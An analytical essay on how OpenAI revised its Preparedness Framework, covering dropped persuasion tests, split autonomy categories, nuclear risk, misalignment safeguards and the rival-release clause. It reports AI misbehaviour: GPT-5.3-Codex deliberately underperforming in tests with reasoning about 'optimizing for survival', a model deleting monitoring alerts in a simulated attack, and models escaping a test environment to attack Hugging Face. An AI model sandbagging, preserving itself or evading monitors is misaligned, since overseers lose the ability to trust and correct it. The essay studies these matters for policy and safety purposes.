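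These are good objections to the tests, but they were not new. The test with the imaginary friend in the Beta version's scorecard would have measured how repeated, personal contact affects political beliefs. OpenAI had therefore identified the right kind of test in 2023 but, judging by the three cards, then used quicker ones. In February it said the rethink was meant to "better assess real-world persuasion risks", which sounds like a plan to improve the tests, but seven weeks later it took persuasion out of the framework.

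The deep research card also shows how much the Medium rating could depend on how OpenAI sold a model. OpenAI argued that deep research wrote impressive arguments but was too slow, too expensive to run and too tightly rationed for mass persuasion, so a propagandist would prefer something cheaper. That argument concerns the product, whereas the Beta version's levels described the model's persuasive ability.

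Deep research reached ChatGPT users before it reached outside developers, who use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software call a model automatically and in bulk. The delay overlapped with the rethink, but it is weak evidence that concerns about persuasion delayed the API release, because the card's discussion of persuasion does not mention the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reported the eventual release as an ordinary product announcement, with prices.

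OpenAI began rethinking persuasion before version 2, but not clearly before the change of government. The o1 system card of early December 2024 shows no sign of the rethink, so OpenAI's doubts surfaced at some point in the following twelve weeks, a period that also includes Trump's inauguration, the release of R1 and Vance's speech. The best evidence for an earlier start is that OpenAI supported its doubts by citing a report on influence operations from October 2024, before the election.

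### Where OpenAI moved the subject

In version 2, OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal. Persuasion did not meet the new criteria, and many of the problems it raises need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would handle the subject by other means:

- its Model Spec, which prohibits using its products to manipulate political views
- a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying
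- investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations
- research on how models persuade and form relationships with users, including effects on emotional well-being
- work on content provenance, meaning technical labels that show where a piece of media came from, through an industry body called C2PA and state legislation in Florida and California

Several of these already existed. OpenAI had trained deep research to refuse political persuasion tasks, and it listed monitoring for influence operations among the protections for GPT-4.5. Some safeguards therefore remained after OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks.

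Under the revised framework, OpenAI no longer has to measure a model's persuasive ability before release, or hold the model back if that ability reaches a set level. None of the five measures replaces either requirement. Provenance labels are an especially poor substitute because they mostly help with images, audio and video, while all of OpenAI's published persuasion tests concerned text.

A ban on misuse is also aimed at users with bad intentions. It helps less if a model manipulates people without being asked to, for instance by encouraging the emotional dependence that OpenAI had mentioned in February. Research on emotional well-being might detect this, but version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to act on the findings.

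Some of the old category survives under other names. In the Beta version, persuasion included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Version 2 mentions social engineering in its definition of Long-range Autonomy, as something a model might need to do during a cyberattack. Deception appears under Undermining Safeguards, and again as a warning sign that a model may be misaligned. Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards are only Research Categories. So OpenAI still studies persuasion when it is a step toward another catastrophe or when the target is the model's overseer, but version 2 leaves out mass political persuasion, the central example in 2023.

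### Which criterion does persuasion fail?

OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which of the five criteria they fail. Applying each criterion to persuasion gives a less clear-cut answer than OpenAI's statement suggests.

Persuasion probably meets the **plausible** criterion, which requires a causal path from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI accepted one such path when it included social engineering in its description of an autonomous cyberattack. The political path is longer. A model might swing an election or inflame a conflict, but thousands of deaths would follow only if many other things also went wrong.

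The case for removal is strong on the **measurable** criterion. OpenAI would need tests whose results closely track the potential for severe harm, and the existing tests did not provide them. Better tests were conceivable, though. Researchers at Cornell University and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories, as Goldman and Kahn noted, so changes in real people's beliefs could be measured. It is more doubtful that a company could do this before every release for harms that build up over months.

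Whether persuasion meets the "severe" criterion depends on whether it is judged at the High or Critical level. Version 2 measures harm in casualties and dollars, and a manipulated election has no obvious value in either, which excludes much of what the High level covered. But at the Critical level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest could surely cause a disaster on the required scale. Persuasion should therefore pass, because the criterion as worded requires only one plausible scenario in the whole capability area.

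Persuasion meets the **net new** criterion on at least one reading. Propaganda is old, and governments were interfering in elections well before 2021, but the criterion also covers harms that would be impossible at the same scale or cost without frontier AI. The Beta version's definition was based on low cost, comparing a Medium model to a "large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".

Apart from measurability, the criterion that persuasion most plausibly fails is that the harm be **instantaneous or irremediable**. People usually change their minds slowly, which leaves time to expose a campaign, answer it or ban the accounts behind it. OpenAI's remark about societal solutions suggests that it had such remedies in mind. But an election result stands for years even if voters later learn that someone deceived them. A sufficiently persuasive model could also weaken the remedies, because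 the people it won over would see nothing to correct.

OpenAI applied this criterion more generously to AI self-improvement, which it kept as a Tracked Category on the grounds that the risk was "potentially irremediable". One could make the same argument for persuasion at the Critical level.

The Research Categories make the decision harder to explain, because they exist partly for dangers that nobody can yet measure well. If bad tests were the main problem, persuasion belonged there. By leaving it out, OpenAI implied that persuasion fails a more basic criterion, which must be how severe the harm is or whether it can be undone. That is a reasonable view of an AI that writes good op-eds, but it is much harder to defend for the Critical level that OpenAI had defined sixteen months earlier. OpenAI did not explain what had changed its mind.

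### The debt to Meta

Two of the five criteria count most clearly against persuasion. One of them, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, was a recent idea that came from the framework of Meta, a competitor.

OpenAI may have borrowed Meta's criterion because it sincerely learned from Meta's approach. A company that wants to concentrate on the worst dangers needs some way to leave out the rest, and asking whether a harm can be undone is sensible. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to like the idea. Its main rivals' frameworks had no category comparable to persuasion, so only OpenAI had promised to hold back a model for being too persuasive. Adopting Meta's criterion removed that disadvantage without requiring OpenAI to acknowledge it.

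### Critics and defenders

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was dropping persuasion after its recent models had risen to Medium risk in that category. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn more generally that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it.

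The test results partly support this objection. GPT-4.5 came within three months of o1 and did far better than earlier models in both games. But the ChangeMyView scores, the only ones that compared models with humans, had not changed since GPT-4o. The published evidence does not show that OpenAI was about to face a High rating.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context". A model that most adults can resist might still be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's levels didn't account for this, since they compared models with typical or exceptional human persuaders and included little about the people being persuaded. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, said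 the change was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

The defenders had the stronger argument about testing. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn quoted anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He argued that such persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than help with a biological or cyber attack. The Cornell and MIT result illustrates the ambivalence, because a model that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory could presumably talk someone else into one, and a company cannot easily remove the second ability while keeping the first.

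That would have been awkward under the Beta version, which required OpenAI to rerun the same tests on the model with safeguards. In MakeMePay, safety training had not clearly made o1 less manipulative. The finished model got payments slightly more often than the version without the training, though it took a little less money. OpenAI might therefore have found it very difficult to bring a model rated High back to Medium without making it a worse writer.

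Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe interpreted the change as meaning that OpenAI now treated persuasion as a matter for regulation or rules on use rather than as a core risk. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive power is "still a contested issue".

It remains unclear whether persuasion should have become a Research Category. The anonymous researcher's points are reasons not to rely on pre-release tests, and they apply about equally well to several capabilities that OpenAI decided to keep studying.

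### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI has continued to investigate misuse. In June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described its banning of two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group had produced comments and images blaming AI data centers for higher electricity prices. In August 2026, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* covered accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel, whose material included copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. OpenAI thought the campaign had reached relatively small audiences.

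These reports show that OpenAI does carry out the monitoring that replaced testing, but not how well it works, because OpenAI can only report the operations it finds. A clumsy campaign would be expected to reach few people, so a small audience is little evidence of what a skilled operator could do with a more persuasive model. Monitoring also starts after release, so it can limit the damage from a dangerously persuasive model but not prevent its release.

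*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, addresses a related question, whether models agree to attempt harmful persuasion at all. It asked models to argue for harmless claims (cake is better than pie), conspiracy theories, and plainly criminal advice, such as kidnapping people for ransom. The original test, in August 2025, covered twelve models from five providers.

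A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on the plainly harmful topics less than 10% of the time, continuing a downward trend at both companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, although its predecessor had attempted it only 35% of the time.

OpenAI's models became less willing to do this after the company stopped tracking persuasion, which gives some support to its claim that it could handle the subject outside the framework. But the test measures willingness, not skill, and its topics are extreme. Ordinary political persuasion, which OpenAI expected to matter for elections, may look harmless one message at a time.

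### The return of "harmful manipulation"

In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back under the name harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and includes influence operations, election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. These are close to the dangers it assigned to the High level in 2023.

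The pressure to include them probably came from Europe. The Californian part of the document covers catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which election interference would not normally do. The drafters of the EU code had been arguing about disinformation and democracy since at least early 2025.

OpenAI sets out three tiers of risk, with descriptions and examples, for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because of the subject's "nascency" as an area of systemic risk, and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess that risk. It also repeats its April 2025 argument that monitoring after release may be a better answer than testing beforehand.

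"Nascency" is an odd word for OpenAI to use, because the company had published four levels of persuasion risk in December 2023 and a suite of tests a year later. If the area was still new to OpenAI in 2026, this is partly because the company had stopped building on that work, at least in public.

### Weighing the explanations

Internal rethinking is the explanation with the most direct evidence. OpenAI named specific faults in its persuasion tests in February 2025, and the published scores show those faults. It has kept the same view of pre-release testing since, even after European rules raised the subject again. But OpenAI described rethinking how to measure persuasion, which would naturally have led to a Research Category with better experiments, and the company chose not to create one.

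Government retreat could account for that last step. By April 2025 nobody in Washington was asking for persuasion tests, the Vice President had attacked efforts to police misinformation, and the European draft had become softer. A company could drop the subject with little political backlash, and might even have seen a risk in keeping it. The events of 2026 only partly support this explanation. When the rules again required some coverage of persuasion, OpenAI restored the heading but not the levels or a commitment to test, which suggests that official indifference did more to ease the removal than to cause it.

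The argument that rivalry led OpenAI to drop persuasion depends on how the category might have constrained it later. Persuasion had not blocked any of the three releases, since all of them were rated Medium, and testing with two automated games took little work. But a High rating could have blocked a release, and competitors had made no similar promise. That gave OpenAI a reason to remove the category rather than fix it, though no document or statement links the decision to that reason.

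Most likely, OpenAI stopped trusting its persuasion tests for good reasons and then, with no government demanding better ones and no competitor running them, decided not to replace them. This would also explain why persuasion did not even become a Research Category, since that would have committed OpenAI to the slow experiments with real people that it had already been avoiding.

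## Model autonomy is split and nuclear risk moved to research

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It kept most of what it had called model autonomy but split it among several categories. A model's ability to speed up AI research still triggers safeguards at set levels, but its ability to survive and copy itself outside human control no longer does. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, which have lighter requirements, and ended its standing search for dangers nobody had yet identified.

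### Where the parts of model autonomy went

In the Beta version, OpenAI rated autonomy on a single scale. A model could reach Critical by conducting AI research on its own, surviving and replicating outside the company, or copying its own weights past existing security.

| Ability | Level in the Beta version | Place in version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chaining varied actions and acquiring resources, such as renting a server or finishing a freelance job | Medium | Closest to Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, both Research Categories |
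| Open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a real codebase | High | AI Self-improvement, High |
| AI research without human help | Critical | AI Self-improvement, Critical |
| Surviving at a profit and replicating with minimal instruction | Critical | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation |
| Copying its own weights out | Critical | No threshold of its own |

Any one of the three abilities was enough for a Critical rating, which could stop development. Of the three, Version 2 keeps only AI research as a trigger.

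OpenAI justified the split by arguing that self-improvement needs its own tests because it poses the distinct risk of a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities. The sample scorecard in the Beta version supports this argument. One of its autonomy tests was whether a model could buy server space, and another was whether it could find ways to train models with less computing power. A model could easily pass one and fail the other, so OpenAI could learn little from a single rating about which danger it faced.

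That is a good reason to separate the abilities, but not to lower the status of some of them. OpenAI justified the lower status of long-range autonomy and replication by arguing that its threat models for them (its accounts of how they would lead to severe harm) were not yet mature enough. Yet in 2023 it had already written a threshold for replication and explained that a model that reached it would be very hard to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The old threshold was vague about what counted as surviving "in the wild", but the self-improvement thresholds OpenAI kept were similarly vague.

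### What a Research Category does

OpenAI promised to publish summaries of its findings on each Research Category where feasible, and listed a "potential response" for each.

| Research Category | What the model would be able to do | Potential response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, tricking people where necessary | If the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a Safeguards Report on misalignment |
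| Sandbagging | Behave differently enough in tests to make the results invalid | Find a test method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Copy itself, resist shutdown, pay for its own operation and commit crimes that together cause severe harm | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with the AI systems monitoring it or plant flaws in safety code | If the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, show that the safeguards withstand this behavior |
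| Nuclear and Radiological | Give real help toward a radiological weapon, or greatly speed up work on a nuclear one, without detection | Heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

None of these categories has High or Critical levels, so a result in one of them doesn't block a release by itself. If a model could work alone for weeks and deceive its supervisors, but stayed below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, the responses for autonomy and undermining safeguards would not apply, because both depend on a rating in a Tracked Category.

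The response to replication comes late for a different reason. If OpenAI found that a model could replicate itself, it would make replication a Tracked Category, but it would then have to agree on levels and safeguards while already possessing the dangerous model. The Beta version had set the level in advance.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new categories but pointed out that OpenAI had promised to publish test results only for the Tracked ones. The essay also said it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure abilities in the Research Categories.

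OpenAI has since published sandbagging results in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no reason to. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment.

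Any sandbagging probably had little effect on the biology rating, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in that category. But OpenAI also used test scores to rule out a High rating in self-improvement, and it described no allowance for sandbagging. Apollo's finding doesn't show that those scores were too low, but it illustrates how a category without fixed duties can be weak. OpenAI could report the behavior without explaining how it had affected the other ratings.

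### The self-improvement thresholds

| | Beta version, under model autonomy | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The model does open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that are a significant step toward self-improvement | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Consequence | Tighter security, and no release until protections reduce the risk to Medium | Security controls that meet the High standard |
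| Critical | The model does AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold gain in compute efficiency | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Consequence | No further development until protections reduce the risk to High | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

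OpenAI gave the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. Four weeks is a fifth of 20 weeks, so OpenAI was assuming that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. It did not define "several months", but the arithmetic for three and six months looks like this:

| Time at the faster pace | Generations at the 2024 pace | Generations at the faster pace | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
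| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months (13 weeks) | 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 | 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 | 15 months |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3 | 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5 | 30 months |

By the time OpenAI could confirm that the pace had lasted three months, it would have built about three new generations of models, or more if each generation sped up work on the next. A rule that halts development at that point comes too late to prevent most of the acceleration.

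OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist. It also requires extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical. So the rule could take effect in time, but only if OpenAI forecasts accurately or recognizes a superhuman researcher when it has one, and Version 2 specifies no test for recognizing such a researcher.

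In the Beta version's example, a model would have been Critical if it found and validated, by itself, one twofold gain in compute efficiency, which means training an equally capable model with half the computing power. OpenAI has not said how many doublings make up a generation. Three generations amount to an eightfold gain if each is one doubling, or a thousandfold gain if each is a tenfold improvement. On either assumption, the lagging indicator requires far more progress than the old example did.

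The new definition is arguably broader in one respect. The old one required the model to do research alone, while the new one's lagging indicator measures how fast models improve, so a dangerous acceleration could count even if people still did part of the work.

thezvi had thought the Beta version's High threshold for autonomy too high, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepted the new one, arguing that models below it aren't frightening in this respect. OpenAI's requirements at High have clearly become less strict. It must protect the model from theft, but the self-improvement rules don't restrict a release or require checks on how the model behaves inside the company. The same essay tentatively called for safeguards against misalignment at High, which makes sense, because a model that does much of OpenAI's research has many opportunities to interfere with it.

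OpenAI's reports on its own work show how hard the High threshold is to apply. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor. One full-time assistant per researcher would be a ratio of 1 to 1, so OpenAI would be well past High if an agent's workday were worth as much as a good engineer's.

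But the ratio measures effort, and agents may waste a lot of it. Use was also very uneven, while the threshold refers to an assistant for every researcher. The median researcher spent just over $600 a day on computing for agents, and those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. OpenAI considered that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction but sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer.

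The tests OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex don't settle the question either. In one, the model had to reproduce engineers' changes to a large internal codebase. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Both measure research engineering skill, but the threshold concerns how much the model helps the whole organization. OpenAI could compare its research output directly with 2024's, although Kahn reported that it had tracked one obvious measure, experiments per researcher, only since January 2025.

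### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The Beta version had one rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Substantial help toward any one of them could raise that rating, and a model was rated High if it enabled someone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat. In version 2, only the biological and chemical threats of these four have levels.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. The first was that a nuclear weapon is very hard to build, even with good advice. Basic design information is public, but the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialized equipment. The second was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A company without access to the relevant classified information cannot easily tell whether a model's answer would help or mislead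 a weapons program.

OpenAI had made the argument about physical barriers before 2025. In the Beta version, it singled out biological and chemical weapons for urgent action "as their material requirements are not as onerous". This suggests that the change followed from a view OpenAI had held for some time. The barriers offer less protection against a government that already has the material and lacks only expertise, but such a government also has less need of a public chatbot.

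Secrecy is a weaker reason to stop rating nuclear risk, because the government could help with the tests. OpenAI had asked the White House for classified threat intelligence on such risks a month before the revision, and version 2 promised to consult US national security officials on how to assess them. If the officials agreed to help, OpenAI might be able to measure the risk without any advance in the science of testing.

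Until then, OpenAI relies on training its models to refuse high-risk questions about weapons, and tests how often they do. Unlike the tests for the Tracked Categories, which use a version of the model that rarely refuses, these tests don't measure how useful the model's help would be if someone got around the refusal.

OpenAI's reasons fit radiological weapons less well. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs neither fissile material nor a secret design. It would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, so OpenAI could have argued that a dirty bomb falls below the threshold of severe harm. Instead, OpenAI said only that nuclear risks were likely to be much more severe and would come first in its research.

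### The end of "unknown unknowns"

The Beta version made the Preparedness team responsible for searching for unforeseen dangers and making the case for any new category. Its sample scorecard had a line for "unknown unknowns" alongside the four named categories. While OpenAI was drafting that version, Mądry told the US Senate that the team had a dedicated workstream for risks "that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

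The best-documented product of that workstream was a public competition, the Preparedness Challenge. OpenAI asked for ideas about less obvious ways AI could be misused to cause catastrophe, and offered $25,000 in API credits to each of up to ten top entrants. It also used the competition to find recruits for the team.

In version 2, OpenAI replaced the search with a general risk assessment and periodic reviews of its categories. The twelve-item change log omits this change, though it notes that OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports removing the category, saying that it had "never made sense" and that OpenAI had ignored it. The essay's criticism of the scorecard is reasonable, since rating an unidentified danger Low is almost meaningless.

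A duty to keep looking for unknown dangers makes more sense than a rating for them, and the new criteria make that duty more useful. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if someone can describe how it would cause severe harm and how to measure it, which is impossible for a danger nobody has thought of. The general risk assessment could still find such a danger, but under version 2 no particular team is responsible for looking. Whether that is a real loss depends on how much searching the Preparedness team did after the competition, and OpenAI has published little about that.

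### Misaligned models inside OpenAI

Version 2 improved on the Beta version's treatment of misalignment, which is closely related to autonomy. The Beta version had only one requirement about misalignment, which was that OpenAI needed dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI didn't say what evidence would be enough.

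Version 2 has a separate set of safeguards for misaligned models, and applies them to large-scale use inside the company. This matters because OpenAI's staff use its most capable models before the public does, often with access to its code and computers. OpenAI can argue that such a model is safe in one or more of five ways:

- It cannot act autonomously.
- It has good values, even in new situations.
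- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would catch it in time.
- It lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this much better than the old requirement but raised concerns about the evidence OpenAI would accept. To show that a model has good values, for instance, OpenAI might test it in difficult situations and examine how earlier models behaved. The essay objected that a scheming model could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after release. Arguments that rely on oversight or restricted access are more promising because they don't require OpenAI to know the model's values.

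Cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category that lists the new safeguards as a requirement at High. OpenAI worded that requirement so badly that it caused a public dispute.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but could no longer rule it out, because it had passed the preset scores on all three cyber tests. In a simulated network, for example, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI added protections against misuse, and at launch it held back full API access, Fortune (2026) reported.

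The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment. The allegation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the safeguards were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

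The disagreement comes from the layout of a table in version 2. For each threshold, one column describes the risks and the next lists the safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy. Autonomy appears instead in the risks column, which states that a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's control over every other risk.

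The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. OpenAI treated each safeguard as a response to a particular risk, which makes the safeguard unnecessary if a model lacks the autonomy to create that risk. Other parts of version 2 give some support to both readings.

OpenAI's reading fits the entry for Long-range Autonomy, one of the Research Categories. That entry calls for a misalignment report when a model with this ability also reaches High in a Tracked Category. If reaching High in cybersecurity already required misalignment safeguards, the entry would add little for models that did so, though it would still matter for the other two Tracked Categories.

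The Midas Project's reading fits the five ways of showing that a model is safe. The first is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would show with tests of long-range autonomy. If the duty began only once a model had long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever use that argument. The argument makes more sense if a lack of autonomy, shown with evidence, is a way to meet the duty rather than an exemption from it. I think this makes the Midas Project's reading the stronger of the two, but not by enough to show that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

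*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out the ambiguity in April 2025, saying it was unclear whether the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI clarified the wording ten months later, in the system card for a model whose release depended on the interpretation, and wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that it did not look ambiguous to him.

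The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI would have struggled to meet the stricter one. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which could not prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report would require. It also had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark for agents that use the command line.

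The available evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model found a key in a log, used the key to enter the network's monitoring system, and deleted the alerts it had set off. But it solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested its ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

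OpenAI assumed the model had High cybersecurity ability because it could not rule that out. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but there it accepted substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, as enough to go without the safeguards. Apollo had found that the model was much better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, and warned that this might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. Apollo tested this with short tasks in which it told the model to commit sabotage, so the results provide little evidence about whether the model would do so unprompted or escape notice.

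California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute produced no public ruling on what version 2 means. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...* that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. If he was right about the model, it needed safeguards even under OpenAI's reading of the framework.

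OpenAI then moved toward applying safeguards more broadly. In August, it described strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), even if the model has neither a High rating nor long-range autonomy. By November, OpenAI was containing research models in sandboxes and testing the alignment of models that its staff used, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

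### Which explanation fits

OpenAI's rethinking explains well why it separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy. The old category combined abilities that need different tests, a fault OpenAI identified. Rethinking also best explains the nuclear change. OpenAI had recognized the material barriers since 2023, and the other two explanations have little support. The interim reporting rules in Biden's order did not cover nuclear weapons, so revoking the order removed no duty to report on them, and there is no sign that nuclear tests had delayed a release.

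The lighter consequences of a High rating in self-improvement are more consistent with competition between AI companies. Customers pay for models that can do long, difficult programming tasks. Under the Beta version, OpenAI could not release a model rated High in autonomy until its protections lowered its score on the same tests to Medium, which might have made it worse at programming. Version 2 instead requires better security, which customers hardly notice. OpenAI also had a principled argument for this change, writing in the change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". But the argument applies most easily to misuse, where a company can restrict what users do with an ability. It explains less well why a model that speeds up AI research needs no checks on its own behavior.

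Self-replication offers the strongest evidence that government retreat influenced the revision. It lost its threshold three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, which had covered it. But the order also covered biology and cybersecurity, which kept their thresholds. Once new laws applied, OpenAI set out tiers of risk in its Frontier Governance Framework for loss of control over a model and for nuclear and radiological weapons. A year of further research may have made those tiers easier to write, but OpenAI left both subjects without thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

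## The clause on rivals' unsafe releases

The rival-release clause, section 4.3 of version 2, allows OpenAI to protect less strictly against a danger it tracks if a competitor already has a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections. The Beta version had no such provision, and critics saw the new one as a sign that OpenAI would follow careless rivals. The conditions in section 4.3 are stricter than that criticism suggests, but a line in section 4.2 lets OpenAI take rivals' models into account without meeting any of those conditions.

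### What section 4.3 permits

The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that such a system could significantly raise the baseline risk, meaning the danger that exists whatever OpenAI does, and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has done this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", so a rival's unsafe release in biology would not allow OpenAI to relax its cybersecurity protections.

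OpenAI must also meet three conditions, each of which leaves something open:

| Condition | What OpenAI must do | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | How large a meaningful increase is, and whether anyone outside OpenAI checks the assessment |
| Openness | Publicly acknowledge the adjustment | Whether OpenAI must name the rival or describe the safeguards it has changed |
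| Comparison | Keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to validate this | How to compare two sets of safeguards, and who receives the information |

OpenAI may find it harder to confirm the trigger than to meet the conditions. It can download and test a rival's model if the weights are public. If the model is available only through the rival's own service, OpenAI can measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, but cannot see how closely the rival monitors users or how quickly it bans them. OpenAI's own safeguards include monitoring and bans, so a rival that relied on them could wrongly appear careless.

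In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI mentioned only rivals that release a high-risk system, but the clause also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it. The difference matters at the Critical level, where OpenAI requires safeguards during development. In principle, OpenAI could relax the protections around a model still in training because a competitor was training a similar one carelessly, although it would struggle to confirm that the competitor was doing so.

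Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards whatever its rivals have done, as it later did with Astra. A rival's release can change only how strong those safeguards have to be. Goldman and Kahn were therefore slightly misleading when they reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

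The clause also sets no end date. If the rival fixes or withdraws its model, OpenAI has no explicit duty to restore its own safeguards.

### A second route, without the conditions

Under section 4.2, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". To judge that risk, it reviews other developers' models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds and any public evidence of how those developers protect them.

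Suppose a rival has released a model with High biological capability and weak safeguards. Under section 4.2, the advisory group could conclude that modest safeguards are enough for OpenAI's next model, since stronger ones would prevent little additional harm. Because OpenAI would not have formally adjusted its requirements, it could argue that it did not have to announce anything or show that its safeguards were better than the rival's. It could also rely on "public evidence", which is a lower standard than rigorous confirmation.

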